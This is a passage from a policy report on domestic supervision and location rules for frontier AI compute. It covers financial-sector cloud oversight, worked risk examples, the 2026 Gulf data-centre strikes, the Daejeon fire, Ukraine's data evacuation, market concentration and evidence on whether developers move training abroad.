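In Britain, by contrast, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties" to the financial sector. The Bank of England and two other regulators supervise the services these companies provide to financial firms. The regulators' rules, in force since January 2025, require a designated company to manage its risks, test its ability to recover and report serious incidents. The company does not have to set up a British subsidiary, but it must name someone who can receive official notices.

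| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Local company | required within 12 months | not required |
| Data centres | may be abroad | may be abroad |
| Power to order a remedy | recommendations only | binding directions |
| Financial penalties | for failing to cooperate with oversight | none |
| Last resort | financial firms must stop using the supplier | the supplier may not serve financial firms |

On paper, British regulators can give a foreign cloud company stronger orders than the EU's overseers can, even though Britain doesn't require the company to have a local subsidiary. A legislature can therefore give regulators the power to issue orders without requiring a subsidiary, or the reverse. Enforcing a British order against a company with no assets in Britain could be difficult, but the largest cloud companies have plenty there. The British system has been slower to start than the EU's. In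 January 2026, a year after the British rules took effect, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

### An address for orders

An establishment rule for frontier AI would give the supervisor a local company that it could fine and give orders to. This would be most useful against a provider with no other presence in the country. For Amazon or Microsoft, which already have subsidiaries in most large markets, the rule would add little unless the law also specified what the subsidiary must be able to do. DORA's overseers have no power to halt a computing job, so a government that copied Article 31 would have to add that power before it could stop a training run.

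If many countries copied the rule, providers would also have to answer to many supervisors. The FSB cites a 2017 survey that found 56 sets of cybersecurity rules and guidance for the financial sector across 25 jurisdictions. One participant in an FSB workshop estimated that financial infrastructure companies and chief information officers spent 30% to 40% of their time complying with different rules instead of fighting attackers. Duplicate inspections do take up the time of the engineers who keep systems secure, though the estimate is one person's guess and comes from an industry that wanted fewer rules.

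Ring-fencing rules require a foreign bank to have both a local company and a local reserve, whereas DORA requires only a local company. The bank's subsidiary has its own funds, so it might survive for a while if its parent failed. A cloud company's subsidiary under DORA may have no data centre or encryption keys of its own, in which case it could not continue the service if its parent stopped providing it.

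The subsidiary also doesn't give customers another supplier. DORA makes financial firms assess their dependence on individual suppliers and prepare plans for leaving them, which may gradually spread their business across more suppliers. But these plans are of limited use because European providers have a small share of the market and every other bank has a similar plan. After the designations, banks across the EU still depended on the same few cloud companies, so an outage at one of them could affect many banks at once.

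## Does keeping compute at home concentrate risk?

Running several data centres reduces risk only if they do not all fail at once. When one event disables several sites that back each other up, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A domestic-supervision requirement can make such failures more likely, because it puts every site within reach of the same war or blackout. It can also remove one possible cause, because a foreign government cannot easily shut down a provider it has no power over. Evidence since 2022 from the invasion of Ukraine, a fire in South Korea and a war in the Gulf is mixed on how these risks compare.

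### Three sites and one shock

In this invented example, a hospital system runs an AI model at three sites in its own country. Each site has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, and the fires are independent. If fire were the only danger, the chance of all three sites failing in the same year would be 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now add a 0.5% chance of a shock that destroys every site in the country. The chance of losing all three becomes

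0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.5%

Nearly all of this comes from the shock, so a fourth or a tenth site at home would make almost no difference.

Suppose the hospital system moves one of its three sites to a second country that has the same risks, and that shocks in the two countries are independent. The chance that both home sites fail is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01², or about 0.51%. The chance that the foreign site fails is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01, or about 1.5%. The chance that all three fail is the product of the two, about 0.008%, which is roughly 65 times lower than with all three sites at home.

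A foreign provider's government may also order it to stop serving the hospitals. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that such an order has a 1% chance of being issued each year and that it would stop every site the provider runs, including any in the hospitals' own country.

| Sites | Provider | All fail, no cut-off risk | All fail, 1% cut-off risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at home | domestic | 0.5% | 0.5% |
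| Two at home, one abroad | domestic at home, foreign abroad | 0.008% | 0.013% |
| One in each of three foreign countries | one foreign company | 0.0003% | 1.0% |
| Three at home | one foreign company | 0.5% | 1.5% |

If there is no risk of a cut-off, hosting everything abroad is the safest arrangement in the table. With a 1% risk, it is twice as dangerous as hosting everything at home. The two are equally dangerous when a cut-off is about as likely as a country-wide shock at home, which here means once in 200 years. A country should therefore host its compute abroad if it fears its neighbour's missiles more than US sanctions, and at home if the reverse is true.

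The cut-off risk barely affects the mixed arrangement. A third home site would protect the hospitals better than the foreign one only if a cut-off were more than about 98% likely. The bottom row shows the result of a location rule that admits a foreign company only if its machines are inside the border, which exposes the hospitals to both dangers.

The example leaves out capacity. If two of three equal sites fail, the survivor can carry the whole load only if it had spare capacity equal to two thirds of the total load. Banks face the same problem with reserves. No one can look up the probability of a war or a cut-off, so the example is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting failures.

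### The strikes on the Gulf data centres

A large attacker can damage several sites at once. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre failures, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

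AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", each made up of one or more separate data centres with their own power, cooling and network links. A customer that keeps copies in two zones should survive a fire or a power cut in either. The UAE region lost two of its three zones. The third kept running, but some of its services faltered, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. AWS told customers to recover from backups in other regions and consider moving their work there.

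AWS's Bahrain region lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. Most customers had left between the two losses, on AWS's advice, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. On 15 September AWS gave up on recovering the remaining data. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company cannot recover anything that customers kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones.

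Some customers could not simply follow AWS's advice, because they had to keep their data in the country. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article 6* (2021) requires banks to keep their master record, including all confidential data, inside the UAE. A bank may share customers' confidential data abroad only if the central bank approves and each customer has agreed in writing beforehand. A bank that had met both conditions in peacetime could have had a copy in Frankfurt. For an unprepared bank, the rule was in effect a ban, because it could not collect every customer's written consent during a missile attack.

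Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, writes that customers under such rules had to wait for the local sites to recover. The central bank then relaxed its position, and by 10 March it had issued short-term "no-objection certificates" that let banks move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), which found no similar step elsewhere in the Gulf. Unlock Blockchain, a trade publication relying on unnamed bank executives, describes case-by-case approvals for backup systems and no permanent change to the rule. Some banks whose systems had not failed asked for the same permission as a precaution.

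The damage the rule did is harder to measure. Three large banks reported outages, as did the ride-hailing company Careem and two payment firms. One of the banks, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, restored its mobile service on 4 March after 48 hours, according to The National's *UAE banks and financial companies operating normally, central bank says* (2026). The bank did not state the cause, and it may well have recovered without any waiver. The central bank said the country's payment systems worked normally throughout, though a regulator would want to say so in wartime. The rule certainly removed a fallback at a bad time, but Christian gives no count of the customers who needed it.

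*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) also argues that localisation makes data centres more attractive targets. Governments require sensitive public data to stay in the country, and companies that want government contracts have to store their own data there too, so civilian and official systems end up in the same few buildings. The argument is plausible, but cloud companies would have built some data centres in the Gulf anyway to be near their customers.

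Ownership may have mattered as much as location. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had aimed at the Bahrain site because AWS hosts work for the American military there. AWS declined to comment on the claim. If that was the motive, an Emirati bank was in danger partly because its cloud provider was American. A local provider would have been a less obvious target, though still not safe in a war.

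The UAE's central bank has an option of this kind. Pinsent Masons' *Sovereign financial cloud launch prompts UAE firms to rethink cloud* describes a cloud for licensed financial firms that the bank set up with the provider Core42. The cloud should give the central bank faster access to information about the firms' risks, and it would reduce duplicated infrastructure. That saves money, but a payment system needs some duplication to keep running after an attack, and if all the banks moved to the new cloud, they would again share a single point of failure.

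### A fire in Daejeon

South Korea's worst failure of this kind began on 26 September 2025 at a government data centre in Daejeon, where contractors were removing ageing lithium-ion batteries from the server floor as a safety measure. One of the packs they had taken to the basement overheated, and the fire burned for almost a day, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025). All 647 government systems counted at the site stopped. Officials later raised the count to 709.

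A member of parliament obtained figures on the backups, which The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports:

| Systems at Daejeon | Number | Share of 647 |
|---|---|---|
| With a standby server ready to take over | 28 | 4.3% |
| With live copies of their data on other storage | 19 | 2.9% |
| With remote backup of some kind | 352 | 54% |
| Destroyed in the fire | 96 | 15% |
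| Destroyed, with a standby server | 0 | 0% |

One of the destroyed systems was a shared drive where about 191,000 civil servants kept their working documents. The storage was too large and slow for external backup, so there was no copy elsewhere and the files were lost.

The lack of a backup explains this much better than localisation does. The fire destroyed one site, and a standby server in another South Korean city would have survived. With the invented numbers above, adding a second home site lowers the yearly chance of losing everything from about 1.5% to 0.51%, without sending any data abroad. Spare capacity may have been harder to find because the government kept its systems in its own buildings instead of renting space, but the backup figures don't show whether it was.

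The government had more power than a supervisor would have over a private provider, because it owned the building, ran the systems and could have ordered any test. It still had almost no standby servers. A domestic-supervision requirement without a duty to test recovery could end the same way.

The national disease agency recovered fastest by using other companies' machines. Its reporting system stayed down until 28 October, but within a day local health offices were sending in cases through online forms from Naver, a South Korean company, and the agency used Google's forms for weekly reports. For the diseases it later checked, the temporary system had recorded 3,913 cases and the restored one 4,098. Some of the difference came from laboratory results that arrived afterwards. A simple substitute can keep an essential service running if the rules allow people to use it.

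A domestic backup might not protect South Korea in a war, because North Korean missiles can reach all of its cities and could disable the Daejeon site and its standby together.

### Ukraine moves its data out

Ukraine faced this risk in February 2022. Its law required certain government data and some private data to stay on servers in the country, but parliament lifted the requirement a week before Russia invaded. In an account that also promotes its cloud services, Amazon says its staff met Ukrainian officials on the day of the invasion and within three days had brought in rugged storage devices to copy data and carry it out of the country.

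About four months into the war, 42 government authorities, 24 universities and many other organisations had moved more than 10 petabytes of data to the company's cloud. PrivatBank, which serves 40% of the population, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of client data from 3,500 servers in under 45 days. The devices were useful because sending this much data over a network is slow. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection running continuously would take about 93 days to transfer 10 petabytes.

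*Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), a brief from the NATO-linked cyber-defence research centre CCDCOE, reports that Russian forces seized data centres and network equipment in Kherson. The brief draws on surveys and interviews with 39 people at 21 Ukrainian organisations. Most of them thought their systems were in more danger from Russian attacks at home than from foreign law abroad. One official said the risk of losing data in the fighting "far outweighs the risk of storing data abroad".

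In the worked example's terms, a shock at home had become far more likely than a cut-off, so even an all-foreign arrangement was better than staying. But the risk of a cut-off remained. More than 85% of the organisations surveyed rely heavily on American technology companies, and several experts said that changing suppliers would mean rebuilding their systems from scratch. The brief's warning example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk declined to activate it for a Ukrainian operation against the Russian fleet, though no government had ordered him to refuse.

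Ukraine loosened its limits on storing data abroad a week before the invasion, and the UAE's central bank loosened its own about a week after an attack. Ukraine had months of warning from visible troop movements, but much of its data left the country only after the invasion. A country that waits for an emergency before allowing copies abroad may find that the network is down or the data center is on fire. It could instead require a current copy in a friendly country at all times, as Estonia does with its "data embassy" in Luxembourg.

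### Fewer providers, or more?

Sites in different countries can still fail together if one company runs them. On 20 October 2025 a fault in AWS's northern Virginia region disrupted online services around the world for about 15 hours. Two automated programs that updated the internet address of a database service interfered with each other and left the service with no address. The machines were undamaged, but other programs could not find the database, and the failure spread to services that depended on it. Customers of Lloyds, a British bank, were among those who lost access.

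The fault affected the whole region, so keeping copies in several of its zones did not help. Customers with a tested copy in another region had a much better chance of staying online. A British rule requiring banks to use self-contained British sites might have spared Lloyds, provided those sites had no hidden dependency on a service in Virginia. An American location rule would expose more customers to a fault like this one if it drew more of the world's computing into northern Virginia.

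Europe's dependence on foreign companies has grown. EU providers' market share fell from 29% to 15% in the five years to 2022, and *The EU's proposed CADA* (Karniyevich and Fazlioglu, 2026) reports no recovery since. Excluding foreign companies would raise that share, but it could leave customers with fewer providers.

Economists measure this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, by figures that NATO CCDCOE quotes. These three contribute

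29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410

and the smaller companies add very little.

To see what an ownership rule could do, suppose that Europe is a fifth of the world market and that the three American companies hold 70% of the European market, in the same proportions as worldwide. European companies of equal size hold 15%, and other foreign companies, each too small to affect the index, hold the rest. Europe then excludes every foreign company, and the European companies split the whole European market equally. Apart from the market shares, these assumptions are invented.

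| Number of European companies | Index in Europe before | Index in Europe after | Index worldwide after (1,410 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,910 | 5,000 | 1,045 |
| 5 | 1,842 | 2,000 | 925 |
| 10 | 1,820 | 1,000 | 885 |

The rule makes Europe's own market more concentrated if there are two or five European companies, and less concentrated if there are ten. The world market becomes less concentrated in every row, because the three American companies lose business to companies they do not control.

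The best reply to the charge that domestic rules concentrate risk is that they could make the world market less concentrated. Three American companies hold most of that market. If rules favoured their local rivals, a fault like the one in Virginia could cut off service in fewer countries on the same day and stop fewer hospitals. But a European hospital that may use only two local providers does not benefit from the diversity of the world market when one of them is down.

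The European figure for frontier AI would probably be closer to two than to ten, at least for some years. Many European companies rent out servers, but few have tens of thousands of the newest chips. European providers would have to grow almost sevenfold to replace the non-European ones, and customers would be short of capacity while they grew.

The index also counts companies without accounting for the causes of failure they share. Ten European providers could still rent space in the same Frankfurt building, depend on the same power lines or install the same faulty software update. Nearly all would buy their chips from Nvidia. If one supervisor made all ten adopt the same shutdown system, a fault in it could stop them together. A government that wants real diversity would have to check for these shared dependencies as well as the owners' nationality.

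### Hosting is easier to spread than training

When a hosting site fails, a great many users may lose the service at once. The largest AI project in the UAE, a planned 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi, could have become such a site. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster near an air base that hosts American troops. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said it will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the site.

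The UAE now seems to be changing the plan. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites four unnamed sources who expect a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus. Officials have also discussed air defences, blast-resistant concrete and putting the most sensitive systems inside mountains, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going ahead as planned.

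Splitting the campus into several sites would help against a fire or a single missile. In the worked example, going from one home site to three removes about two thirds of the risk. The remaining risk is a country-wide shock, which for the UAE means another war with Iran. The March strikes disabled two zones within about a day, so a few more sites in the same small country might not be enough.

A copy abroad would protect better against that danger, and an AI model is easier to copy abroad than a bank's records. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. The 10-gigabit connection that would take 93 days to send Ukraine's data could send the model in about 13 minutes. Many uses, such as translating a document, also need no stored records abroad. It is harder to find idle chips there and to get permission from the developer and the supervisor. A hosting rule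 that forbids foreign copies would rule out one of the easiest protections to set up.

The loss of a training site does less immediate harm than the loss of a hosting site. Developers regularly save the state of a run so they can resume after a fault. Suppose a run should take 90 days and a missile destroys the site on day 60. A developer with a recent copy elsewhere needs 30 more days on a cluster of the same size, or 60 days on one half as large, but a developer whose only copies were at the site has to start again. That would be expensive, but models already in use, including those in hospitals, would go on working.

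Training is also much harder to spread out, because its chips have to be close together. A rule that keeps frontier training at home therefore tends to produce a few very large sites, which are easy to find in satellite images. This is partly an advantage for a country that worries mainly about unsafe models, because its inspectors have fewer places to visit.

The number of sites matters more for theft. Each extra copy of the weights gives the developer a backup but also gives thieves another target. If each site has an independent 1% chance of a successful break-in each year, a developer that keeps copies at ten sites has a 9.6% chance of having the weights stolen each year. Using fewer sites reduces this risk, especially if the developer spends the savings on guarding them.

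Putting several developers at one site can also make theft less likely but the loss of all their models at once much more likely. Suppose three developers keep their weights at separate sites, each with an independent 1% risk of theft a year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 3%, and the chance that all three are stolen is one in a million. If the developers share one site with the same 1% risk, and a break-in exposes everything there, both chances are 1%. The expected number of stolen models is 0.03 a year in both cases, but a single break-in at the shared site could give a rival state the leading models of a whole country.

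A shared site would need substantially better protection to make up for this. That may be possible, because good security staff are scarce and a large site can afford more of them. A supervisor could also keep several developers' weights apart within one building, with separate keys and staff, making it harder for one break-in to expose them all.

### Large and small countries

A rule that keeps compute at home concentrates much less physical risk in the United States than in a small state. American sites can be thousands of kilometres apart, and Texas, the eastern United States and the western United States have largely separate power grids, so few physical events could disable all the sites. Bahrain is about the size of New York City, so its sites would all be close together.

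The next table repeats the worked example for two invented countries, changing only the yearly chance of a shock that destroys every home site.

| | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a country-wide shock | 0.05% | 2% |
| Three home sites all fail | 0.05% | 2% |
| Two home sites and one abroad all fail, no cut-off | 0.0009% | 0.03% |
| An all-foreign arrangement is worse if the cut-off risk exceeds | 0.05% | 2% |

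Moving one site abroad lowers the small country's risk by about 2 percentage points and the large country's by only 0.05. The small country can also accept a much higher risk of being cut off than the large one can before it should bring everything home. But it may face a higher risk too, because it is less able to retaliate.

Small countries also have fewer providers. If only one domestic company can host a frontier model, a domestic-ownership rule gives it a monopoly, the maximum score of 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. Its bankruptcy or a bad software update would then disrupt service across the country. A group of countries can reduce this risk by adopting a shared rule that allows hosting in any member country. Under an EU-wide rule, a Portuguese hospital could keep a backup in Finland, far from most things that could go wrong in Portugal. A backup in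 Spain might be too close, since the April 2025 blackout cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal together.

For the United States, the larger concern is how its rules would affect other countries. An American hosting rule would move machines out of countries such as Norway and Japan, and users there would lose a nearby site that could keep running if American sites failed. The rule would do little to concentrate training further in the United States, since most of the compute is already there. But it would discourage developers from keeping a second large training site in an allied country, where training could continue if American sites had to stop.

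## Would developers and compute providers move abroad?

An American rule would keep training sites out of Norway or Japan only if developers obeyed it. They could leave the United States and take the work the supervisor wanted to watch with them. Whether they would leave depends on what they have to move, whom the rule binds and how much business they would lose.

### What can move, and how fast

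A single training run is the easiest thing to move. The saved state of a half-finished run is a large file that a developer can send abroad within hours. Training data is bulkier, but people can carry it. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* recounts a Wall Street Journal investigation that found that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives full of training data into Malaysian data centres and trained models there on chips covered by American export controls.

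The hard part of moving is finding enough free chips in one place. The 36,000 chips that ByteDance plans to use in Malaysia are Nvidia B200s, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. At 40% of their rated speed, they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. But providers usually already have customers for clusters this large, so a developer in a hurry to leave might wait months for one.

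Hosting can also move quickly, as it did when PrivatBank moved its hosting out of Ukraine during the war, but legal limits on data and the need to stay near users often restrict such moves.

Companies rarely move an existing data centre, but they can build the next one in another country at little extra cost because they have not yet paid for a site. Construction and a power connection typically take one to three years, and in many countries the supplier needs an American licence to deliver the chips.

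A company can change its legal seat in a few months, but persuading engineers and investors to follow takes longer, and the old home government may not accept the change. American tax law, for example, generally still treats a company as American if its former shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent, unless the group does substantial business in its new home country.

### Whom the rule binds

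Suppose France decides that frontier training must take place with providers that French authorities supervise. The law also has to say who must obey.

If the requirement binds anyone who trains in France, a developer can avoid it by training in Norway while keeping its Paris office, staff and French customers.

If the rule binds French companies wherever they train, a developer cannot avoid it by renting chips in Norway and would have to stop being French. How hard that is depends on how the law defines a French company. A new parent company in Dublin might be enough if the definition is based on incorporation, but not if it is based on where the managers work or who controls the shares.

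If the requirement binds anyone who sells a frontier model in France, a developer can't avoid it by moving abroad. The developer can only comply or give up the French market. The EU's AI Act already works this way, applying to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it.

A rule tied to sales does not cover a developer that sells nothing in France, so a foreign company could still do a dangerous training run and keep the model for its own use. The rule also stops working if several countries use it to dictate where training happens. A developer can host copies of a model in both France and Japan, but it normally trains the model once. If both countries required domestic training, the developer would have to train twice or leave one market. Rules on how a company trains, such as required safety tests and incident reports, avoid this conflict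 because one training run can satisfy both countries.

### When leaving pays

Suppose a rule adds $0.8 billion a year to a developer's compute costs, and moving abroad would cost $3 billion, or $0.6 billion a year spread over five years. The developer would gain $0.2 billion a year by leaving if it kept all its home customers. But if it lost $0.5 billion a year in profit at home, leaving would make it $0.3 billion a year worse off, so it would stay.

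The table varies these invented numbers, in billions of dollars a year.

| Case | Compute cost saved | Cost of moving | Home profit lost | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its home customers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Loses some home customers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Loses the same customers, spreads the cost over ten years | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Keeps its home customers, pays 10% interest | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.01 |
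| Builds only its next site abroad | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

If a developer has five years to recover the cost of moving and pays no interest, it will stay at home if moving would reduce its home profit by more than $0.2 billion a year. The United States and the EU can threaten a loss of that size much more credibly than Portugal can. Interest at 10% would cancel almost the whole gain from moving, even for a developer that keeps every customer.

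The last row assumes that the next site would bear $0.3 billion of the extra annual cost at home, and that building it abroad would add a one-time cost of $0.5 billion. The developer gains as much as it would by moving everything, while spending a sixth as much. A supervisor should therefore expect to lose new sites first. For several years it might see no company leave and wrongly conclude that the rule had no effect on location.

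### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

Chinese developers have made the largest known move of frontier training across a border. Jacobs, citing the Financial Times, reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that training shifted steadily to data centres in Singapore and Malaysia after April 2025, when Washington tightened its controls on a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The developers rented chips from non-Chinese operators, which American rules then allowed. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds solid evidence of the practice and thinks Alibaba and ByteDance relied mainly on these rented chips to train their most advanced models.

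The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). Southeast Asia had three quarters of the foreign sites. The institute says this compute is hard to measure because providers rarely name their customers.

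ServerNews, a Russian technology site, gives the forecast in H100-equivalent chips. Chinese companies' remote access would grow from 1 million in 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027, and the Chinese total from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. The number inside China would therefore grow from 3.6 million to 6 million, so Chinese companies also expected to expand at home.

Chips were clearly the main reason for going abroad. DeepSeek, which had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the controls tightened, kept training in China. The Independent Singapore's *China's AI champions shift training to Southeast Asia* (2025) reports that companies increasingly ran their finished models on Chinese chips, which were cheaper and carried less political risk. ByteDance also had a commercial reason to go abroad, because it earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and wanted capacity for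 those customers.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China. If developers had trained abroad only to get chips, some training should then have returned to China. The forecast from October suggests that it did not, but this is only a partial test, because the most powerful Nvidia chips were still unavailable in China and developers that wanted them still had to go abroad.

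Chinese supervision does not seem to have driven the move. A developer that trains a chatbot in Malaysia and then offers it to the Chinese public must still register it with the Chinese authorities, because that duty depends on where its users are.

This case shows that companies can move frontier training abroad on a large scale within a year or two. But they were escaping a near-ban on the best chips, which is a much stronger reason to move than a few per cent increase in compute costs.

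### Why Malaysia?

Chinese developers went abroad because they needed Nvidia chips. To explain why so many chose Malaysia, ServerNews, citing the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, points to Singapore's pause on new data centres between 2019 and 2022, when electricity was short. Malaysia, just across the strait, offered tax breaks, quick permits and industrial power at half the price or less. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved 86 data-centre and cloud projects worth about $30 billion, according to Báo Mới's *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tìm cách lách lệnh hạn chế chip AI*.

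Compute providers have moved abroad with their customers. Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators are expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. In Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*, James Chai of the ISEAS research institute in Singapore attributes the enormous size of the region's data centres to Chinese demand.

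Singapore's pause on new data centres is the best example here of a territorial rule that pushed them over a border. But the pause was close to a ban and did not involve supervision, and few countries have a neighbour so close that has cheap power and good cable links.

The American remote access rule of November 2026 applies to Chinese customers using data centres in other countries, so it tests whether a government can still control a workload that has moved abroad. Holland & Knight explains that splitting the work between linked data centres does not avoid the rule, because they count together towards the threshold, and that the rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train models on behalf of Chinese ones. The deadline for existing sites is 17 February 2027, so the effect is not yet visible.

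Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* expect Malaysia to lose most from the curbs. They also point out that Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States. If the companies did so, the curbs would draw some Chinese training to the United States, where American officials would have much stronger powers over it.

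### Manus and the company's seat

A Chinese developer could also try to escape the new rule by becoming a foreign company. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had already moved abroad for other reasons. Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that Manus raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, closed its Chinese offices in July and moved to Singapore without asking Beijing. Its parent company re-incorporated there. The move got around both American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on taking technology and capital abroad.

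The move caused no apparent trouble. Meta then bought Manus for more than $2 billion in December 2025, and within ten days the deal had run into difficulty with the Chinese government, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing’s long arm hangs over Meta-Manus deal*. In March the authorities summoned the two founders to Beijing and later barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April 2026 they ordered the parties to undo the sale.

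It was unclear at first how China would enforce an order against a Singaporean company. But two of the most important people involved were in China, and Meta complied. It cut Manus off from its internal data systems at the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would be independent again and warned that some users might lose their data, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

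Carl Li, a Chinese lawyer quoted in Business Standard, concluded that regulators no longer look only at where a company is incorporated, and may also consider where the technology came from, where the research took place and who the founders are. A company can change its address in a few weeks, but not where it did its early research. In The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups*, analysts expect Chinese founders to choose between staying in China and setting up abroad from the first day.

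The order may have come too late to protect the technology. Manus staff had already worked in Meta's Singapore offices for months, and a government cannot take back what Meta's engineers learned. *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge* (Kam, 2026) treats the case as evidence that Chinese talent and technology are hard to regulate once they are offshore.

Manus moved because of access to American capital and both governments' rules on investment and technology transfer, not because of supervision of dangerous AI. It was also small and owned little hardware, so it could move faster than a company with several data centres. France or the United States would have trouble copying Beijing's response, because their courts would be unlikely to let officials stop founders from leaving the country over a supervision rule.

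### The Gulf campuses

American companies have also backed very large data centres in the Gulf, including Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. Gulf governments offered power, land and capital, which had become harder to find quickly in the United States. The companies were not trying to avoid supervision, because the United States had no system for supervising training runs.

American officials imposed more conditions in Abu Dhabi than in Texas. In 2024 they made G42, the Emirati company now in charge of the campus, sell its stakes in Chinese companies as a condition of access to Nvidia chips and a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced chips to G42. A 1-gigawatt site can power roughly 500,000, at about 2 kilowatts each including cooling.

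The Gulf campuses add to American capacity more than they replace it. OpenAI was building in Texas at the same time, and the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as their own. Iran's strikes have since made building in the Gulf riskier.

A future American rule combined with cheap Gulf power could still lead a developer to move. Suppose the power would save it $0.4 billion a year and staying under the rule would cost it $0.4 billion a year. Neither alone would cover the $0.6 billion annual cost of moving in the earlier example, but together they would leave a gain of $0.2 billion a year. The developer would probably blame the rule and the government would blame electricity prices, although the move would depend on both.

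### Products withheld from the EU

Companies cannot avoid the EU's rules on products by moving, so some have kept products out of the EU for a time. In 2023 Google's Bard chatbot arrived there about two months after its wide release elsewhere, following questions from the Irish data protection authority. Meta's social network Threads arrived five months after its launch elsewhere. In 2024 Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and released them there about five months after the American launch.

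Meta went further with some of its Llama models. The licence for Llama 3.2, from September 2024, did not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to use the versions that process images. Europeans could still use products that others had built with those versions, so an American software company could sell such a product in Germany even though its German competitors could not build one.

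The companies said regulation drove these decisions, but they had an interest in blaming it, since Apple and Meta were both fighting EU regulators at the time. The laws concerned privacy and competition, and none of the companies closed a European data centre over them. EU customers mostly got the products late, which harmed them, but less than never getting the products would have.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and it later opened offices in several European cities.

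### What environmental rules suggest

Nobody has measured how developers respond to supervision of their compute. The closest comparison comes from environmental law, where economists have studied whether strict rules drive factories to countries with weaker ones, known as "pollution havens". A review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) finds that strict rules can reduce trade, jobs and investment in the short run, especially in energy-intensive industries. These effects are small compared with those of transport costs, access to skilled workers and closeness to customers.

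Hanna (2010) studied American multinationals after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act. Companies affected by the new rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. But most of their business stayed where it was, as it would for a developer that builds only its next site in another country.

Research on carbon prices measures leakage, the share of a country's emission cuts that reappears as emissions elsewhere. Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 25 studies, most of them simulations, and found average leakage of 14%, with a typical range of 5% to 25%. The average fell to 6% when the country also charged importers for the emissions from making their goods. This charge works like a rule tied to sales, because a company cannot avoid it by moving its factory abroad and shipping the goods back.

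Studies of actual behaviour tend to find less relocation. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad. However, the EU gave many manufacturers free permits, so they had little reason to leave.

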